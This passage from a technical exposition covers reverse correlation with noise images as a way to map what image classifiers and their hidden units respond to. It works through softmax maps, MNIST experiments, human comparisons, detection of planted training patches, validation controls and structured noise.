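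The number of images the method needs depends on how evenly the responses split. For a linear classifier with two classes, the squared relative error of the map is a multiple of d/N, where d is the number of pixels and N is the number of images. The first column below gives the share of the rarer label when the images are noise alone, or the error rate when the noise is added to a signal.

| Rarer response | Multiple of d/N | Images for a 10% error at 28×28 |
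|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 123,000 |
| 16% | 2.3 | 179,000 |
| 2.3% | 7.6 | 598,000 |
| 0.13% | 69 | 5.4 million |

When the labels split evenly, probing a classifier through its labels takes only 57 per cent more images than probing it through its score. If the classifier makes few errors on a known signal, stronger noise makes the experiment more efficient.

### What the average means for a softmax classifier

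Let q_k be the share of noise images with label k, and m_k the mean of those images. The product q_k m_k is the response-weighted average for a response of 1 when the label is k and 0 otherwise. The gradient of this response is no help, but the share q_k changes smoothly if the experimenter moves the centre of the noise away from grey. xcorr's *Reverse correlation* (2020) derives the link from a method of black-box optimisation: the response-weighted average, divided by σ², is the gradient of the mean response with respect to that centre. The derivation never differentiates the response, so it covers labels too:

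q_k m_k = σ²∇q_k

Adding a faint pattern shaped like m_k to every noise image therefore raises the share of label k more than adding any other faint pattern with the same total contrast.

It is tempting to read m_k as the classifier's template for class k, but a softmax classifier shows why this is wrong. Suppose the classifier computes a linear score z_j = w_j·x + b_j for each class, as logistic regression does, and converts the scores into probabilities:

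p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raising z_k raises p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k), while raising another class's score z_j lowers it at the rate p_k p_j. The chain rule gives ∇p_k = p_k(w_k − Σ_j p_j w_j), and Stein's lemma turns this into the noise average:

E[p_k x] = σ²E[p_k(w_k − Σ_j p_j w_j)]

The map is thus a contrast between the weights of class k and the average weights of all the classes, each counted by its probability on the image in question. Because the probabilities add up to 1, it can also be written as a sum over competitors:

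E[p_k x] = σ² Σ_j E[p_k p_j](w_k − w_j)

A competing class j matters to the extent that j and k both get substantial probability on the same noise images. If the classifier returns only its top label, E[p_k p_j] becomes the probability density of a tie between k and j for first place.

More images do not turn this map into w_k. Adding the same pattern to the weights of every class changes no probability and no label, so the labels contain information only about differences between classes. The following classifier has three classes, two pixels, zero biases and σ = 1:

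| Class | Weights | Share of labels | q_k m_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 32.4% | (0.18, 0.29) |
| B | (2, −1) | 32.4% | (0.18, −0.29) |
| C | (0, 0) | 35.2% | (−0.36, 0) |

Class A has its largest weight at the first pixel, but its map is brighter at the second, because the first pixel does not separate A from B. Class C's weights are all zero, but its map still has a dark first pixel, because darkness there lowers the scores of both A and B.

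The entries in the last column add up to zero for any classifier because the noise has mean zero. With two classes, the maps are therefore negatives of each other up to scale. If the classifier assigns 90 per cent of the noise images to one class, that class's mean image is only a ninth as strong as the other's. The map of a very common class mostly shows the negative of whatever triggers the other classes.

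In a deeper network, the gradient of each score replaces w_j and changes from image to image. The map therefore averages contrasts over many different gradients, with the same risk of cancellation as for a single unit.

The following pseudocode computes the maps for K classes. The error of each class's map depends on how many images received that label, so the counts are worth saving.

```
count = zeros(K);  total = zeros(K, d)
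repeat N times:
    x = noise image of d values, Normal(mean 0, SD σ)
    k = label of x
    count[k] = count[k] + 1
    total[k] = total[k] + x
for each class k with count[k] > 0:
    map[k]   = total[k] / count[k]
    error[k] = σ * sqrt(d / count[k])    # expected length of the error
save σ, count, map and error
```

### Digit templates from white noise

Borji and Lin applied the second form to a convolutional network with 99.2 per cent test accuracy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They gave it one million white-noise images of 28 by 28 pixels and averaged the images that the network assigned to each label. For the digits 0 to 7, the average was easy to recognise. When they fed the ten averages back to the network, it labelled nine correctly and classified the average for 8 as a 2.

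The classifier labelled most of the noise images 8. Borji and Lin suggest that 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. The zero-sum rule makes the failure of the map for 8 less surprising, because the average for such a common label is faint and depends mainly on the other nine classes. The label may also have little to do with the shape of an 8, since as σ approaches zero, the classifier gives every noise image whatever label it gives a uniform grey image. Borji and Lin do not report their σ, but repeating the count at several noise levels would show whether the share of images labelled 8 depends on it.

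They also varied the number of images from 1,000 to a million in tenfold steps. The maps began to resemble digits at about 10,000 images. Weighting each image by the network's confidence, or keeping only confident labels, made no significant difference.

To measure how much information the maps contain, they used them as a classifier. Each test digit got the label of the map with which it had the largest dot product. They did the same with maps from a logistic regression, which had 92.46 per cent test accuracy, and with two sets of templates that require more access:

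| Templates | Source | Test digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Network maps | Noise and the network's labels | 25.8% |
| Logistic-regression maps | Noise and the regression's labels | 47.6% |
| Class means | Training digits and their true labels | 63.1% |
| Logistic-regression weights | The trained model | 83.8% |

Chance is 10 per cent, so both sets of noise maps contain real information. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a convolutional network's maps classified 23.71 per cent of test images correctly, and the class means classified 28.69 per cent correctly. The gap is small mainly because the class means perform poorly too, as objects in photographs vary so much in position and colour that no single template per class works well.

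Logistic regression allows a direct check of the softmax formula because its scores are linear and its true weights are known. The maps were 36 points less accurate than the weights. Sampling error is unlikely to explain most of this gap for common classes, because with 100,000 images under a label, the error in the mean image has a length of about 0.09σ. Subtracting the other classes' weights need not reduce accuracy either. If all ten weight vectors were perpendicular and equally long, with equal biases, each map would be w_k minus the mean of all ten, times a common factor. Subtracting the same pattern from every template does not change which one scores highest, so the maps would classify as well as the weights. The loss therefore probably comes from unequal classes. Their maps differ in length and include the other classes' weights in different proportions, and a dot product favours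 long templates. Scaling the maps to equal length before the comparison would be a simple test of part of this explanation.

Borji and Lin also tested whether the maps can change the network's decisions. They mixed a map with a digit and counted how often the network gave the map's label. With 80 per cent map and 20 per cent digit, it did so 21 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 10 per cent. When they used the mean training image of the target class instead of the map, in the same proportion, the network gave the target label 99 per cent of the time. The maps had more effect on pure noise than on digits. An equal mixture of noise and map received the target label in 20.7 per cent of cases, and a mixture with 80 per cent map received it in 67 per cent. The maps therefore shift the network's decisions towards the intended label, but much less than averages of real digits computed without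 the network, so they are not the images to which the network responds most strongly.

### Does a recognisable map mean human-like features?

The maps from logistic regression, a multi-layer perceptron (a network without convolutions) and a recurrent network did not look like digits. Borji and Lin infer from this difference that convolutional networks may extract features in the same way as the human visual system and share its mechanisms and biases.

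The accuracy figures make it hard to treat a map's resemblance to a digit as evidence about how a classifier works. The logistic-regression maps looked like nothing in particular but classified 47.6 per cent of the digits correctly, compared with 25.8 per cent for the recognisable network maps. Part of this gap is expected, because template matching is linear, like logistic regression and unlike the network. But this also means that the recognisable maps capture only a small part of what gives the network its 99.2 per cent accuracy, and the rest may or may not be human-like.

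The resemblance could also have a simpler explanation. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere and pools neighbouring outputs, so adjacent pixels tend to affect a score in similar ways and the map is smooth. Logistic regression has a separate weight for every pixel, and nothing forces neighbouring weights to be similar. People recognise smooth strokes more easily than speckle, even if the speckle separates the classes better. Blurring the logistic-regression maps would show whether digits appear in them too.

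On CIFAR-10, the maps of a convolutional network did not resemble the classes, which is a further problem for the inference. Borji and Lin suggest this is because the photographs are less well aligned than the digits. If alignment decides whether a map is recognisable, the resemblance on MNIST depends on the dataset at least as much as on the type of network. No person labelled the noise in these experiments, so there was no human map to compare with.

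Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, made that comparison for judgements of gender. They started from a face midway between the average male and average female face, and added noise made of sinusoids at five spatial scales, with 4,092 random amplitudes per image. They retrained the last layer of VGG-Face, a convolutional network trained to identify individuals, to classify gender. The network then labelled 20,000 noisy faces, and sixteen students labelled 1,000 each. For the network and for the students, they mapped the difference between the mean noise in faces labelled female and the mean noise in faces labelled male. The two maps had a correlation of 0.73.

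Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to sort objects into 1,000 categories. With a retrained last layer, it classified gender with 89.3 per cent accuracy, but its map had a correlation of −0.04 with the human one. VGG-16, which has the same layers as VGG-Face but was trained to classify objects, also produced a map very different from the human one, so the architecture does not seem to be the reason. They conclude that a human-like map requires earlier training on identifying faces. This matters for Borji and Lin's inference because all three networks are convolutional and only one of them produced a human-like map.

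Song and colleagues also used each map as a template on 26,902 real faces. The scores of male and female faces differed by 1.62 standard deviations with the VGG-Face map and 1.58 with the human one, compared with 0.30 for a scrambled map. With the AlexNet map the difference was −0.35, which means the scores tended slightly towards the wrong sex. AlexNet itself classifies nearly nine faces in ten correctly, so, as with the digits, a poor template does not imply that the network is a poor classifier.

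One weakness of the AlexNet result is that its map reflects only the male unit, whereas the network's decision depends on the difference between the male and female units. AlexNet tended to label noisy faces male, so Song and colleagues instead counted a face as male if the male unit's activation was above its mean over all noisy faces. They report that the two criteria give nearly identical maps for VGG-Face, with a correlation of 0.99, but that does not guarantee the same for AlexNet. Keeping the difference between the units and moving only the threshold would have balanced the labels without changing what the map measures.

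The second weakness is sampling error. With 4,092 amplitudes and 20,000 images, the map of even a perfectly linear classifier would have an error of about 57 per cent of its length. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that the templates differ or that the map is mostly noise. Comparing maps from two halves of the images would help to tell which. Sampling error may also help explain why the match between VGG-Face and people fell from 0.87 for the coarsest noise to 0.11 for the finest. Song and colleagues take this fall as evidence that the shared information is coarse, which fits earlier research on how people judge gender. But the coarsest scale has 12 amplitudes and the finest has 3,072. If each fine amplitude has only a small effect, sampling error alone would lower the correlation.

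Comparisons of this kind still test more than accuracy does. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) study face identity recognition and argue that a network that performs as well as people is truly equivalent to them only if it also processes equivalent features of the stimulus.

### Finding a planted patch

A classification image can be useful even when it shows nothing recognizable. Borji and Lin used classification images to look for tampering with the training data. An attacker can add a small patch to some training images and change their labels, so that the trained network gives the attacker's label whenever the patch is present. Accuracy on clean images remains high, so an ordinary test would miss the tampering.

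They poisoned three training sets:

| Dataset | Images with a patch | Patch | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half of the 0s | x shape, top left | 1 |
| MNIST | Half of the 8s | c shape, top right | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of the birds | H shape, top right | Cat |

The two digit networks were close to perfect on clean test images but completely misclassified 0s or 8s that carried the patch. The digits in their classification images looked much as before, except for a strong new spot where the patch had been. The tampering was also visible in the CIFAR-10 network's map. For comparison, Borji and Lin averaged the gradient of the classification loss over the training images. The patch was visible in this average too, but less clearly, and the method requires the network's weights and training data, while the noise maps require only the network's labels.

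This works because training on the poisoned 0s gives the patch's pixels a large effect on the difference between the scores for 1 and 0. When noise in that corner resembles the patch, the label 1 becomes more likely, so the pattern builds up in the average. Digits rarely reach the corners, so clean training data does little to make a network respond there, and the new spot is easy to see.

These conditions favoured detection because the patch was always in the same place and had strong contrast, and Borji and Lin already knew where it was and had a clean network's map for comparison. A patch that can appear anywhere would spread its effect over the whole map. A trigger that works only on a recognisable 0 might leave no trace, because white noise almost never contains a 0. A clean map therefore does not rule out tampering, though a suspicious spot is a good reason to test the network with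 that pattern on real images.

### Classes that noise never triggers

Borji and Lin's multi-layer perceptron and recurrent network never labelled a noise image as 1, so there were no images to average into a map for that class. If none of N noise images receives a label, we can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/N of this noise, at this σ, falls in the class's region, or three in a million for a million images.

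A network that never labels a noise image as 1 may still label every real 1 correctly, because real 1s are far from anything the noise contains. A noise image of 784 pixels typically has a correlation of about ±0.04 with any given digit, and the best match in a million reaches only about 0.17. An empty class does not show that the digit is unusual either, since the convolutional network labelled enough noise images as 1 to produce a recognisable map.

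An empty class means that on each noise image, some other class scored higher. A low bias can cause this even if the class's weights are excellent, just as it can keep a ReLU unit off. The problem grows with the number of classes. In an experiment with structured noise, 564 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes stayed empty for ResNet-152.

If the classifier also returns scores or probabilities, the experimenter can use those instead of the label as the response. The average E[p_k x] can be estimated even if the classifier never picks class k, although this may take many images if p_k is always tiny. A map of the score difference z_k − z_j avoids this problem, because the difference varies from image to image even when class k scores far below class j.

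With labels alone, the usual solution is to return to the first form and add the noise to a base image close to the boundary of the missing class. Song and colleagues morphed the average female face into the average male one in 500 steps and chose a face that VGG-Face rated 54 per cent likely to be female. With noise added, VGG-Face's labels split 59 to 41, which is close to the most efficient ratio. Someone without access to probabilities can find such an image by morphing between two real images and finding where the label changes. The map then describes the choice between those two classes near that base image, and another base image may give a different map.

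## Testing whether a noise map describes what the unit does

White noise contains every possible pattern, but only faintly. If a unit responds to one specific pattern, even a million noise images may not include a clear example of it, and the unit's map then describes only how the unit behaves when that pattern is missing. Such a map can be free of sampling error and still predict the unit's response to photographs poorly.

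### How far noise reaches

If a filter w has length 1, its response w·x to noise images x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the images have. A noise image has length of about σ√d, where d is the number of values in it. An image of the same length that points exactly along w therefore gives a response of σ√d. For a 32 by 32 colour image, d is 3,072, so the matching image gives a response of about 55σ, while a noise image with the same overall contrast typically gives one within one or two σ of zero.

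If a unit with this filter switches on only when w·x exceeds 5σ, about 0.3 noise images in a million pass the threshold. A picture of the same contrast passes if the cosine of the angle between it and the filter is more than 5/55, or 0.09, which is a weak resemblance. The gap between noise and matching images grows with the receptive field:

| Input | d | Matching image | Cosine needed to pass 5σ |
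|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 colour patch | 27 | 5.2σ | 0.96 |
| 14×14 grey patch | 196 | 14σ | 0.36 |
| 32×32 colour image | 3,072 | 55σ | 0.09 |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 388σ | 0.013 |

The largest value of w·x in a million noise images is about 4.9σ. Values up to this size cover almost the whole range up to the matching image for the 3 by 3 patch, but only the lowest 9 per cent of that range for the 32 by 32 image. A thousand times as many images would raise the largest value only to about 6.1σ.

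Noise can also almost never activate a unit that has no high threshold. Suppose the unit needs four independent features at the same time, each at a strength of at least 2σ. Each feature reaches that strength in 2.3 per cent of noise images, but all four do so together in only 0.27 images in a million. Units in deep layers probably depend more on such conjunctions than on single high thresholds.

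A silent unit at least gives a blank activation map, which warns the experimenter. A unit with a second, weaker response is more deceptive. Let u and w be perpendicular filters of length 1, let σ = 1, and let the unit compute

0.1 u·x + ReLU(w·x − 5)

The map, divided by σ², is 0.1u + 0.0000003w, which is indistinguishable from a faint copy of u. With 32 by 32 colour images, the picture that matches u produces a response of 5.5, and the picture that matches w produces 50. The map is a correct average gradient over noise, but it leaves out w, the pattern that drives the unit nine times as strongly as u does.

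### Published maps of hidden units

The strongest result is the exact match Borji and Lin report between noise maps and trained weights. However, they give no similarity score, and they show the trained weights for comparison only in the first layer. The match is good evidence that their code worked, but it doesn't support their maps for deeper layers.

In their CIFAR-10 network, Borji and Lin compared average activations instead of maps. They averaged the activations of three convolutional layers and a late fully connected layer over noise, and then over real images. The two sets of averages were very similar in the fully connected layer and less so in the convolutional ones. Borji and Lin explain that the fully connected layer comes immediately before the decision, so a noise image can only receive a label if its activations there resemble those of real images with that label. This explanation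 is reasonable, but it also means that sorting the noise by label produces much of the agreement. The lower similarity in the convolutional layers is more informative, because those are the layers where people most want to use noise maps.

Researchers also ran a causal test. They averaged the sixth convolutional layer's activations over noise images labelled "car" and mixed the result into the network's activations for a picture of a frog. The network then labelled the frog a car. The method worked easily for some target classes, such as cat and bird, and less well for others, such as horse. So the activity that noise evokes in this layer can push the network's decisions about real images toward a chosen class. But the test used the average of a whole layer, which can be useful even if the maps of many of its units are not.

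*Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) reports covariance maps for hidden units in a model of visual cortex that learns without labels. The units are in a layer meant to resemble the complex cells of primary visual cortex. The stimuli were 500,000 random colour frames of 10 by 10 pixels, a large number for frames with only 300 values each. Four example units each had several excitatory patterns that differed mainly in phase and spatial frequency. One unit preferred horizontal patterns and had a single dominant one, and another preferred certain colours. The suppressive patterns differed from the excitatory ones in position or preference.

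The number of patterns is weak evidence that these units are complex cells, because the number depends on the sample size and because the analysis did not remove the response-weighted average. The similarity between the patterns of one unit is stronger evidence, because a unit that tolerates small shifts of an edge should have exactly this set of patterns, and a random mixture of inputs would rarely produce it.

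A more demanding test is whether the map predicts the results of a separate experiment. *Reconstructed spatial receptive field structures by reverse correlation technique* (2021) does this test on VGG16, which has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks. It measures each unit's tuning for orientation and spatial frequency with gratings (striped patterns), and its selectivity for image categories with photographs. It then uses response-weighted averages and covariances to estimate the receptive fields of all convolutional units. In blocks 3 and 4, the covariance analysis recovered receptive fields that predicted the units' selectivity for visual features.

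These units lie well beyond the first layer. The architecture gives them theoretical receptive fields 24 to 40 pixels across in block 3 and 60 to 92 pixels across in block 4. The result shows that second-order maps measured with noise can still apply to other stimuli in the middle of a real classifier. But a preferred orientation is easier to predict than a response to a photograph. A photograph combines many orientations and frequencies, and a unit may respond to the combination in a way that gratings, which each have only one orientation and one frequency, don't reveal.

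Li and colleagues used noise to compare two models of mouse visual cortex. One is convolutional and the other is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other through attention. For one mouse, they mapped 8,372 output units of each network, one unit per recorded neuron, with 500,000 uniform-noise images. They then took the absolute value of each map, fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to it and discarded the worst 5 per cent of the fits. On the grid of 36 by 64 pixels, the curves had these average standard deviations:

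| Network | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Vision transformer | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Across the five mice in this dataset, the transformer's predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.319, compared with 0.300 for the convolutional network's. Li and colleagues suggest that the transformer's narrower fields let it learn features tied to a location, which would help explain its better predictions.

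The two networks predict the same neurons' responses almost equally well, but their maps differ in horizontal width by about 40 per cent. Both learned only from responses to photographs. Many different responses to noise are compatible with that training data, and the architecture probably determines which of them a network produces. A noise map of such a model is therefore weak evidence about the neuron, even if the model predicts the neuron's responses to photographs well. The same applies to an image classifier, because training on photographs does not directly constrain how its hidden units respond to noise.

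### From simple stimuli to photographs

Two studies from the same laboratory at the University of Washington measured how well simple stimuli drive the units of image classifiers. Neither used white noise, but their stimuli serve a similar purpose. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018), showed AlexNet 362 white shapes on black, made from 51 outlines at up to eight rotations. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. In the convolutional layers, the range of responses to the shapes was on average at least as wide as the range for 362 photographs. From the first fully connected layer onwards, it was only a third to a half as wide. Across all layers, 13 per cent of units gave zero response to every shape.

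Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a less favourable result with bars. Fu presented 33,984 black or white bars of different lengths, widths, orientations and positions to AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, a network with connections that skip layers. For each unit, Fu added up the bars that evoked more than half the maximum response, weighting each bar by its response. To make the reference map, Fu searched 50,000 photographs for the 100 patches that excited the unit most, then used guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient, to find which pixels in those patches mattered.

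In AlexNet's second layer, the horizontal centres of the bar maps and the reference maps had a correlation of 0.81. The agreement fell quickly in deeper layers, where the reference fields were mostly central but the bar maps placed many of them off to one side. The overlap between the maps also fell with depth in AlexNet and VGG16. Coloured bars helped with some units, including one that responds most strongly to magenta, but did not change the trend. Fu concludes that bars are unreliable beyond the early to middle layers. This conclusion fits AlexNet and VGG16 better than ResNet18, where the overlap peaked at the sixth convolutional layer and showed no clear trend.

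Fu's explanation is that bars drive the units too weakly. For most units in AlexNet, the best black or white bar evoked less than half the average response to the ten best photographic patches, and no unit responded more to a bar than to its best patch. Pospisil and colleagues found wide response ranges in the convolutional layers, which seems to contradict this result, but they compared their shapes with photographs drawn at random, few of which contain the pattern that a given unit prefers. Fu compared the best bars with the best of 50,000 photographs. An experimenter who checks noise against a few hundred random photographs could therefore miss a similar gap between the responses to noise and to the best photographs.

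White noise probably does worse than bars for many units. If a filter has length 1 and spreads its weight evenly over a bar of 100 pixels, an aligned bar with pixel value σ gives w·x = 10σ, while noise gives values with a standard deviation of σ. Fu's results are therefore a reason to doubt noise in deep layers, but they don't measure how badly it fails there. For noise, Fu's ratio becomes a unit's largest response to noise divided by its mean response to the ten photographs that excite it most. If the result is far below 1, the noise has covered only a small part of the unit's response range.

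*Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) describes convolutional networks trained to predict retinal responses, some to white noise and some to natural scenes. It uses response-weighted averages to show the features of their hidden units. The models trained on noise learned small first-layer features, about 200 micrometres wide, while those trained on natural scenes learned more diverse features, with lower spatial and temporal frequencies. This is probably partly because natural images contain so much coarse structure.

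This comparison concerns training on two kinds of image, whereas noise probing leaves the network unchanged. It is still relevant to how experimenters can use the probing results, because a model built from a unit's responses to noise includes the features that matter for noise, and these may not be the ones that matter for natural scenes.

A single unit can also use different features for different images. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, studied this in three-layer networks trained to predict how retinal ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. They measured how much each hidden unit contributed to the output at each moment, then found groups of units that act together using a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a few components at a time. When they computed the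 gradient of a cell's response at individual moments, its shape changed with the combination of active groups, from a familiar centre with a surround to oriented or textured patterns.

Natural scenes may produce these gradients in different proportions than noise does, or produce some that almost never occur with noise. The average over noise may then match none of the patterns that drive the cell in natural scenes, even if the experimenter made no mistake.

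Melander and colleagues also distinguish a unit's receptive field from its projective field, its effect on later stages. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they found that fewer channels contributed to a decision than were active at every layer they examined. An active channel can also reduce the score of the winning class. A noise map of a hidden unit describes only its receptive field, so even a perfect map does not show whether the network's decision depends on that unit.

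### Checking the code and the sample size

A map can be wrong for many reasons, so it helps to run the checks in a fixed order, starting with the quickest. The order also makes failures easier to interpret, since a map that fails to predict the unit's responses to photographs could be the result of faulty code.

Begin with first-layer filters, whose weights are known. For a 3 by 3 colour filter and 2,800 noise images, the expected error in the pre-activation map is 10 per cent, so the cosine between the map and the weights should be about 0.995. A lower value points to an error in the procedure, and the kind of mismatch often identifies it:

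| Map compared with the weights | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Right pattern, wrong scale | Preprocessing changes the noise variance, or batch normalisation rescales the filter |
| Bright and dark exchanged | Batch normalisation has a negative gain |
| Same amount added to every pixel | The noise has a nonzero mean |
| Pattern shifted or cut off | The code uses the wrong position, stride or padding |
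| Pattern mirrored | The code flips the kernel |
| Colours exchanged | The code and the network order the colour channels differently |
| No pattern | The code pairs responses with the wrong images |

The next check is the cosine c between the maps from two halves of the noise. If it is low, either the sample is too small or the true map is blank. Adding images can distinguish the two, because doubling their number should raise the cosine to about 2c/(1 + c) unless the true map is blank. A value of 0.30 should become 0.46, then 0.63 after another doubling. If the cosine stays near zero, the next thing to try is the covariance.

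When a map has many pixels, even a small cosine can be too large to be chance. Two unrelated random maps of 3,072 values have a cosine of about ±0.02, so a cosine of 0.10 shows that the unit has some first-order preference. But a cosine of 0.10 also corresponds to an error of 212 per cent in the combined map, so most of what the map shows is still sampling error.

For covariance maps, comparing individual eigenvectors can make a stable result look unstable. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, small sampling errors can rotate their eigenvectors within the plane they span, so the patterns look different in each half of the data even if the plane itself is stable. It is better to project each unit-length eigenvector from one half onto the space spanned by the accepted eigenvectors from the other half, and to check that the projection's length is close to 1.

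### Shuffled responses and random weights

Agreement between halves does not rule out errors that affect both halves in the same way. Suppose a unit ignores the image and always returns 1. If the experimenter uses uniform noise between 0 and 1 and forgets to subtract its mean, the map is close to 0.5 at every pixel. With 1,000 images in each half, the two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.9997.

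Shuffling the responses reveals this error, because it leaves the uniform map unchanged. Any structure that remains comes from the noise or from the analysis. The shuffled responses must go through the whole analysis, including any smoothing, curve fitting and selection of units, because each of these steps can create structure.

Pospisil and colleagues applied this control to their shapes. They fitted each unit's responses with a model of its preference for boundary curvature at a particular angle around the shape's centre, and measured the correlation between the model's predictions and the responses. They then shuffled each unit's responses across the 362 shapes and refitted the model. The correlation was below 0.07 for 99 per cent of units after shuffling, but above 0.07 for 99 per cent of units with the original responses. The model's flexibility therefore explains very little of the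 fit.

The same control would strengthen measurements of receptive-field width. Fitting the bell curve to shuffled maps shows what widths and fit quality the procedure gives when there is no receptive field, which provides a threshold for rejecting poor fits. Li and colleagues discarded the worst 5 per cent of fits, but this rule keeps poor fits if more than 5 per cent of maps are poor. Fu used a fixed threshold, accepting a centre only if the bell curve explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in the map. In AlexNet's second layer, 151 of 192 units passed.

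Random weights test whether training produced the structure in a map. The experimenter keeps the architecture, draws new weights from the distribution used before training, and repeats the probe. A convolutional network with random weights still has maps with a clear shape, because more paths lead to a unit from the centre of its receptive field than from the edges. In a stack of three 3 by 3 convolutions, the numbers of paths along one dimension are

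1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

In two dimensions, the central pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. If the weights are independent with mean zero and we ignore the ReLUs, the map's typical magnitude at each pixel grows with the square root of the number of paths, so the centre is about seven times as strong as the corners before any training. A round, central blob is therefore poor evidence that a unit has learned anything.

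If trained and random networks give maps with similar properties, the properties come from the architecture. The maps can still describe their units correctly, but the claim that learning produced the pattern fails. Testing that claim requires measuring the property, such as how strongly the maps prefer one orientation, in many units of both networks and comparing the distributions. Pospisil and colleagues did this for their curvature model. In an untrained AlexNet, 14 per cent of units still had a correlation above 0.5, but none reached the highest values found in the trained network. A correlation of 0.5 in a single unit would therefore have been weak evidence of learning, although the two distributions clearly differed.

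Besides being arranged differently, newly drawn weights often have a different spread from trained ones, and their biases usually start at zero. A useful second version of this control is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer and keep the biases, because this changes only how the weights are arranged.

### Predicting new noise and photographs

The remaining checks use the map to predict the unit's responses. The mapping images are grouped by a·x, where a is the map and x is the image. As with a neuron, the unit's mean response in each group gives a curve g, and the predicted response to a new image is g(a·x). If a covariance analysis gives several filters, g is a function of the projections onto all of them.

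Predicting a unit's responses to new noise images tests whether the map fully describes how the unit responds to noise. A frozen network gives the same response to the same image every time, so a perfect model would explain all of the variance. Real neurons vary between trials, so Pospisil and colleagues had to correct the neurons' correlations for this variability before comparing them with AlexNet's.

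If the halves agree but the prediction is poor, the unit depends on something that the map omits. For example, a model based on the leading eigenvector fully explains |w·x|, while one based on the average explains none of it. Sampling error also lowers the score, but the experimenter can correct for it when the prediction is a straight-line function of a·x. The squared correlation between a·x and the responses is, on average, about 2c/(1 + c) times what an error-free map would achieve, where c is again the cosine between the halves. With a squared correlation of 0.30 and c = 0.43, an error-free map would reach about 0.50. Explaining the other half of the variance would require a nonlinearity, more filters or both.

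Most readers of a noise map care about whether it predicts the unit's responses to photographs. The unit from the beginning, 0.1 u·x + ReLU(w·x − 5), passes every check that uses noise, given enough images, and its map explains more than 99.999 per cent of the variance on new noise. But a 32 by 32 colour photograph with the same contrast as the noise and a cosine of 0.2 with w produces a response of 6.1, plus whatever u contributes. One with a cosine of 0.2 with u and 0 with w produces only 1.1. The map fails to predict the larger response.

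A map's success or failure at predicting responses to photographs can mislead, because neighbouring pixels are correlated. Suppose each image has two pixels whose values have a correlation of 0.9, and a unit responds only to the first pixel, but a faulty map shows only the second. The map's predictions are uncorrelated with the unit's responses to white noise, but on these images the correlation is 0.9, so the map explains 81 per cent of the variance. A high score on photographs therefore needs to be compared with the scores of wrong maps, such as those of other units in the same layer. If these maps predict the unit's responses almost as well as its own map does, the score reflects coarse brightness more than the unit's particular pattern.

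The opposite error arises with filters for fine detail. Suppose a linear unit takes the difference between the two pixels, with w = (1, −1)/√2, and sampling error has added 0.2 × (1, 1)/√2 to its map. The map still explains 96 per cent of the variance on white noise. In the correlated images, the sum of the pixels varies far more than their difference, so the small error accounts for much of the prediction and the score falls to 57 per cent. The method is valid for this unit, and more white-noise images would reduce the map's sampling error. An experimenter should check whether the score rises with the sample size, or use average gradients to reduce the error, before concluding that a map does not transfer to photographs.

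The curve g is also unknown for some photographs, because they can produce values of a·x far outside the range that noise covers. The correlation between a·x and the response avoids this problem because it needs no curve, though strong nonlinearity in the unit will lower the correlation. One can also fit a new curve to some of the photographs and test it on the rest. If the new curve predicts the responses well, the map has the right direction and only the original curve fails to transfer. If the prediction stays poor, the unit uses features in photographs that the map does not contain.

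The following pseudocode computes the main scores. It requires the mapping noise, a fresh set of noise images and two separate sets of photographs:

```
a = map from the mapping noise
g = mean response to the mapping noise, grouped by a·x
for test in (new noise, photographs):
    r = responses of the unit to the test images
    direction[test] = correlation of r with a·x
    for each of 100 other units in the layer, with map b:
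        store correlation of r with b·x as a control for this test
new_noise_score = 1 - mean((r - g(a·x))²) / variance(r), on new noise
h = curve fitted to a·x and the responses on the second set of photographs
photo_score = 1 - mean((r - h(a·x))²) / variance(r), on the test photographs
reach = largest response to noise / mean of ten largest responses to photographs
```

A selective unit responds weakly to nearly all photographs, so a map can score well on a random sample and still fail on the few that excite the unit most. A useful additional test is to rank a large set of photographs by predicted response and count how many of the 100 that actually excite the unit most appear in the predicted top 100. With 50,000 photographs, a random ranking would get 0.2 of them on average. A map that finds 40 has captured a good part of what excites the unit, even if its predictions for ordinary images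 are mediocre. If a map predicts ordinary images well but finds almost none of the top 100, it describes the unit's weak responses and misses the pattern for which the unit is selective.

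## Using structured noise or noise around a real image

If a unit's largest response to white noise is far below its responses to the photographs that drive it most strongly, more noise of the same kind will hardly help. The experimenter has to use different images, and can correlate the noise pixels, present photographs, draw random images from a model of photographs, add noise to a single photograph, or run a search that chooses each image based on earlier responses. All of these can produce larger responses, but the average may then reflect the statistics of the images as well as the unit, or describe the unit only near one image.

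### Correlated Gaussian noise

White noise spreads its contrast evenly over all patterns. Blurring it makes neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so a unit with a broad, smooth filter responds more strongly. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the response-weighted average is ΣE[∇r], so multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ recovers the average gradient. In a direction where the noise has variance λ, the sampling error of the average is proportional to √λ. The correction divides by λ, so the error of the corrected map is proportional to 1/√λ and is larger where the noise has little power.

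One example is a filter with 100 weights of 0.1 (so its length is 1) and a ReLU that switches on when w·x exceeds 5. Each pixel has variance 1, and every pair of pixels has the same correlation. The last column assumes that the experimenter knows Σ and subtracts the mean response.

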